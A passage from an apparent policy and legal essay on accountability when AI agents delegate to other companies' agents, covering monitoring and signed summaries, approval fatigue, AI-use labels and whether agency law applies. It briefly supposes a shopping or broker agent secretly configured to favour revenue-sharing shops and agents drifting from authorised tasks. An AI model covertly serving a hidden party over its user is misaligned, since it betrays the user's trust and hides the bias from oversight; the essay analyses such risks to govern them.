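Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each company monitor the one it hired and send a signed summary up the chain. An outside body would first certify each company's monitoring. The broker company might report that the booking was complete and had passed its checks, without naming the booking company. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, could show that a program had processed the passport data correctly, but not that an agent had understood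 a date. The companies would keep their full logs and open them to an outside examiner only in a dispute.

This reply is limited because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the timing and number of checks can reveal how a company works even when the contents stay secret. Investigators also need to connect events across several companies, which undermines privacy. Records for a €400 ticket should probably favour privacy, while records for medical treatment should be easier to trace.

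Another objection is that people who get constant requests for approval will approve them without checking. Tomašev and colleagues expect this, because people stop paying attention to alarms that go off too often. They would let routine steps pass and require a person to give reasons, or to step in, when the risk or uncertainty is high. The wording of the request also matters. The traveller might well have noticed the mistake if asked "Buy a non-refundable ticket for Thursday 6 May?", but "Allow agent 7731 to delegate?" would not have helped them catch it.

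A label stating that AI was used has the opposite problem, since it will soon surprise nobody. Information theory measures how much the answer to a yes-or-no question tells the listener, on average, in bits. If a share s of all work involves AI, the answer is worth

−s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s).

Disclosing whether AI was used gives a client an average of 1 bit of information when half of all work involves AI, about 0.14 bits when 98% does, and none in a chain made up entirely of AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues describe European and Chinese rules that require marks on AI-generated content. These marks can still help people who wonder whether a picture is real, but they would not help a client decide what to check.

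The best reply is to ask what was checked instead of whether AI was used. The ministry would learn much more from a list of the rows that nobody had compared with the original study than from the words "AI-assisted". The traveller would also benefit from knowing whether the ticket was checked against the request. Such a record stays useful even when every party uses AI, because the amount of checking still varies. Honest workers may also lose less by disclosing it, since it shows the care they took.

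### Whether agency law applies

The traveller has a contract with the assistant company but not with the booking company. The booking company might still owe the traveller duties under agency law, since a human subagent can owe duties directly to the principal. Legal scholars disagree about how far agency law applies when the intermediaries are AI agents.

The formal obstacle to applying agency law to AI agents is that a legal agent consents to act under the principal's control, which software does not do (*AI Agents and the Law*, 2025). Cheong and colleagues add that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while a model's trainer, its host, the developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. They prefer statutes that divide duties among these parties, with strict liability for some kinds of harm.

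Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, agrees that agency law lacks the tools to deal with such hidden influences but wants to rework it rather than abandon it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent that its developer has configured to favour shops that share their revenue. If the broker agent had favoured one airline for that reason, the traveller would have had no sign that the agent was disloyal.

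Kolt finds agency law useful for identifying problems. A human agent sometimes has to ask what an instruction means, as the booking agent should have done about "5/6". But the duty to report relevant facts is hard to apply when it is unclear what an AI agent "knows". Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on agents that act so fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Deven Desai (2026) also uses agency law to identify problems, but would solve them through software design rather than rules written for humans. A booking form that accepts only one date format fits that approach.

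Others think existing law can cope. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the scholars Gervais and Nay argue that courts already infer intent from conduct, attribute it to companies, which have no minds, and hold employers responsible for what their employees do. *Liability for AI Agents* concludes that the law of civil wrongs needs targeted refinements instead of an overhaul, because courts have handled similar uncertainty about causes in medical malpractice cases.

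Under an exception to the employer rule, an employer is usually not liable when an employee abandons the job for private purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. *Acting with AI* (2026) compares an AI agent that drifts from its task to such an employee and would use the log to find where it left the authorised path. Cheong and colleagues reply that the comparison is awkward because an agent has no private purposes. They are probably right, since the booking agent was trying to do its job when it bought the wrong ticket. Treating its mistake as a frolic would also give deployers a defence much like the one California has ruled out. Injured people would still have another way to claim under *Acting with AI*, which also applies strict product liability to drift.

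Nearly all of this debate concerns the common law of countries such as the United States and Britain. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, criticises the debate for leaving out civil law and other legal systems. The traveller's three companies could easily be in Germany, Brazil and Singapore, and the traveller might have to find out which country's law applied before asking any of them for €400.
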